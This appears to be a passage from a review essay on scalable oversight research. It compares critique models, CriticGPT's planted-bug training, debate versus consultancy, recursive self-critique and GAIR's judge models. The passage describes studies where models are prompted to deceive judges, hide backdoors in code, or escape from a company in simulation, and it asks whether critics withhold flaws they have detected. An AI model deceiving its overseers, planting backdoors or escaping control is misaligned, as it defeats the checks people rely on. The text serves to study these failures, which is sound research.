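Two features of the design make the result look somewhat better than it is. The researchers excluded one person from each group of five because that person did better alone than the model did. This fits the logic of sandwiching, but it also removes the people whom the model was least likely to help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for someone supervising a superior system. Participants could use this feedback to learn which tactics worked, but they seem to have learned little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

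### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more specific form of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. A reader who had missed this could confirm it in seconds.

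Labellers then listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques written by the model. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more faults and took little extra time. They might have been accepting false complaints, so the researchers had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted complaints valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest.

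Saunders and colleagues also examined whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't mention in its critiques. They had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used the model's critique of each answer, with a person rating how serious the reported flaw was. If the model's estimates pick better answers than its critiques do, the model has probably detected flaws that its critiques left out.

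The model's critiques did worse than its private estimate on summaries and a logic puzzle, but better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries was about the same for small and large models, so larger models don't seem to close it automatically. The gap doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, because the model might recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the summary has a flaw without knowing what it is.

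The verdicts of Auto-J and Safety-J may likewise depend on something their critiques leave out. MetaCritique can't detect this because it scores only what the critic wrote.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. To make training data, OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well with it.

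Planting a bug solves a problem that MetaCritique leaves open, because the contractor who inserted the bug knows what a good critique must mention, and nobody has to be skilled enough to find the bug. Training without planted bugs produced much worse critics, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques were good.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found many more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers say that better reviewers surely exist, but OpenAI used these reviewers' ratings to train its models.

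A critic that reports more problems is more likely to mention the real one, and also more likely to invent some. McAleese and colleagues compare this with the trade between precision and recall. They control it with a search. The critic has to quote a passage of code and comment on it. The search tries four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds, which gives 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

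reward model's score + λ × number of passages quoted

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.7. The first ranks higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.2 the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the second does. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for training a model, because finding out would mean repeating the training at each one.

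CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. When contractors started from its critiques, they caught about as many real problems as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. They deleted its comments more often than they added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering. This is some evidence for having a person check the critic's output, even if that person finds fewer bugs than the critic.

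The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, though identifying which answers deserve a second look is also useful.

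CriticGPT's evaluation also includes severity, which MetaCritique leaves out. Raters separately recorded whether a critique missed a serious problem, whether it caught the known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or quibbles, and how helpful it was overall. In the bridge example, these ratings would probably favour the critique that caught the six-month error, despite its mistake about the cost.

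### Debate before a weaker judge

A single critic may mislead a judge who can't check its claims. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model has an incentive to expose the deception. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using difficult questions about stories from QuALITY. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. A judge who hadn't read the story then chose between the answers. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

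| What the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy lost when the judge couldn't read it. The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several versions and using the one that a separate model rated most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Skill in arguing evidently helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, at least when the evidence was in a story that both had read.

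The experiment's setup favors debate. The judges were weaker only because they hadn't seen the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater could give the judge a small piece of evidence that the judge could accept without trusting the debater. Two models arguing over a step in an advanced proof can't always do the same for a judge who doesn't understand the mathematics.

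Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adding mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They used weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. This is a modest standard, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer misleads the judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefits the DeepMind team found on broader reasoning tasks as limited.

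Results from 2026 suggest that the value of debate depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and over 40 with model judges, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The rise is barely significant (p = 0.044) and the fall is not (p = 0.068). Among 40 experiments, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, so neither figure is firm. Still, the title's contrast between people and models is a reason for caution about using model judges as stand-ins for people, as many debate experiments do.

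*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An agreed answer is easier for a weak judge to follow, but it gives no protection when both advisers make the same mistake, a weakness GAIR's ScaleEval shares.

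*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training. It studies whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers more accurate reward labels after a debate than after consultancy or after reading only the answer, and its title indicates that debate helps.

Most users read one model's answer and decide whether to accept it, rather than watching a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this puts them in the position of the judge in consultancy. The paper proposes accepting an answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check missed a false claim 20% of the time and the misses were independent, all three of three checks would miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But checks by the same model would rarely be independent, so the real figure would be higher.

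### Where GAIR's work fits

The experiments differ in whether the checker is weaker than the system it checks, whether a person makes the final decision, and where the researchers get the right answer.

| Work | Checker and checked | Who decides | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People who are less accurate than the model, or level with it | A person | Answer keys |
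| Saunders and colleagues | People who could do the task unaided, given time | A person | Planted flaws and labellers' judgments |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors who find fewer bugs than the critic | A person, in the team condition | Planted bugs and bugs that earlier raters had found |
| Khan and colleagues | Judges who haven't read the story | A person or a model | Answer key |
| Kenton and colleagues | A weaker model judging stronger ones | A model | Known correct answers |
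| Auto-J | A judge trained by GPT-4, which was stronger than most models it judged | Auto-J | GPT-4's judgments, filtered by human preferences |
| MetaCritique | GPT-4 checking mostly weaker critics | GPT-4 | GPT-4's reference answer and critique |
| Safety-J | Depends on the chatbot | Safety-J | Experts' labels and reference critiques |
| GAIR's weak-to-strong method | A weaker model supervising a stronger one | No one: a program compares final answers | None in training, an answer key in testing |

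Auto-J makes evaluation cheaper, but it doesn't test the oversight of a superior system. It learned to grade answers by imitating GPT-4, a better judge, so adequate supervision was already available at a higher price.

GAIR's work can still contribute to oversight. Using critiques to help people requires a model that writes them and a way to tell whether they are improving. Auto-J is an open model that writes critiques, and MetaCritique scores them on precision and recall, which correspond to the two qualities that McAleese and colleagues had to trade off. Shao and colleagues later showed with DeepSeekMath-V2 that checking whether reported faults are real can be part of a working training method.

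The case against these components is that they work best where they aren't needed. MetaCritique needs a reliable reference, and when the system under review is the most capable one available, no better model can write it. The answers in MetaCritique's test set also contained ordinary mistakes, whereas consultants and dishonest debaters deliberately try to deceive the checker. GAIR's judges give their own verdicts, so the tests can't show whether their critiques would help a person decide better or only more confidently.

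The objection is largely right about Auto-J and MetaCritique, but it also applies in part to the other laboratories. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries weren't very hard for people to judge. The bugs planted in CriticGPT's tests were necessarily ones that a contractor understood. No experiment in the table tested a supervisor against a system that was better in every relevant way. The more important difference is that the other laboratories deliberately made the supervisor weak in some respect and measured how much it improved with help. GAIR did this only in its weak-to-strong work, where the strong model's vote often mattered more than the supervisor.

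Planted faults could bring MetaCritique closer to an oversight test. An experimenter would alter a sound answer and use a record of the change as the reference claim. Recall would then measure whether the critic reports a known fault, without requiring a stronger model to find it. Checking the critic's other claims would remain hard. The experimenter could also show Auto-J's critiques to people grading these answers and count how many planted faults they find with and without the critiques.

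### Whether a critique is easier to judge than to write

People who can't judge an answer might still be able to judge a critique of it, or, if that is also too hard, a critique of the critique. Wen and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, tested this idea with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five exams.

Some participants answered the questions directly. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, criticised them and gave their own answers. A third group saw two answers and two critiques, criticised the critiques and gave their own answers. One critique of critiques takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final judgment), so it is fair to compare it with a majority vote that takes the same effort. The table gives the share of correct answers.

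| Exam | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among answers, equal effort | Vote among critiques, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

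Critiques of critiques beat single answers by 12 to 24 points. With equal effort, they beat a vote among answers by 2 to 9 points and a vote among critiques by at most 4 points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Reading other people's reasoning clearly helped, but the second level of criticism added little beyond what more first-level critiques would have provided.

The study also doesn't directly measure whether participants could tell a true critique from a false one. They could have ignored both critiques and solved the problem themselves. The researchers treat higher accuracy, greater confidence and shorter working times as signs that the task had become easier. Confidence rose in all five exams, while working time fell in four and rose slightly in mathematics.

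The next experiment had people supervise a model that outperformed them. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 answered harder questions in mathematics and English, then criticised their own answers up to two levels deep. In mathematics, people alone got 43.8% right and the larger model got 63.3%. People who read the model's answers and criticised them reached 68.8%. Most of that 25-point gain over people working alone came from the model, and the human reviewers added about five points to the model's own score.

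Wen and colleagues write that people consistently did better than the AI output they were reviewing, and their figures show this in 10 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy was lower with a third level of criticism than with the second in three of the four combinations of model and exam, which is evidence against the claim that the task keeps getting easier. With about 64 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance, in either direction.

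Models gained much less from the same procedure. Given one right and one wrong answer to criticise, Qwen2.5-14B ended with the right answer 55.5% of the time and Google's Gemma 2 9B 42.3%, compared with 50% for picking one of the two at random. When both answers were wrong, Qwen reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. These are small models, and newer ones are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but adding levels of criticism can't replace that ability.

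GPT-4 did better at checking critiques for MetaCritique, but the task was easier because GPT-4 checked one claim at a time and had a reference answer. Splitting a critique into claims may well make it easier to check, but GPT-4 was less accurate without the reference answer.

### What happens as the gap widens

An oversight method that works on today's models may fail on better ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. The games are the party game Mafia, a debate that the overseer judges, a search for a backdoor that the opponent has hidden in a program, and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from its company.

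They rated each model with Elo scores, which come from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's score in the game and H is the opponent's. Equal scores give 50%, and an opponent 400 points ahead leaves the overseer a 9% chance. The researchers then plotted these scores against each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. In Mafia and debate, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. With backdoors, the opponents gained more, mainly because abler models were better at producing a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those by abler models were no harder to detect.

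Their theory also covers nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, a game might give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, while the final opponent is 400 points more capable. If each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game, supervising that opponent directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each of two steps and wins each with a probability of 76%, for 58% overall. With four equal steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but the total falls to 52% because there are more steps that can fail.

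For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best number of steps would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the escape simulation. But a debate judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, so the estimated benefit of debate at that gap is less than two percentage points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites debate's first place without this qualification.

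The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that the steps are independent, and because the opponents were models prompted to misbehave. But the approach exposes a gap in single agreement rates such as Auto-J's 55.0%, which applies to one mixture of answers from 2023. A developer can't use that figure to predict how fast the judge's accuracy would fall as the models it judges improve.

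### Citations between the groups

GAIR's clearest debt to these laboratories is the OpenAI experiment that Yang and colleagues adapted for their weak-to-strong work.

There is little sign that GAIR's work influenced scalable oversight research elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues published before GAIR had released a judge. The CriticGPT paper cites no GAIR work, although MetaCritique had appeared about six months earlier and measures much the same trade-off between true claims and missed faults. Precision and recall are standard terms in information retrieval, so the two teams could easily have applied them to critiques independently. Engels and colleagues cite the OpenAI weak-to-strong paper but nothing by GAIR, and the main text on recursive critique cites no GAIR work either.
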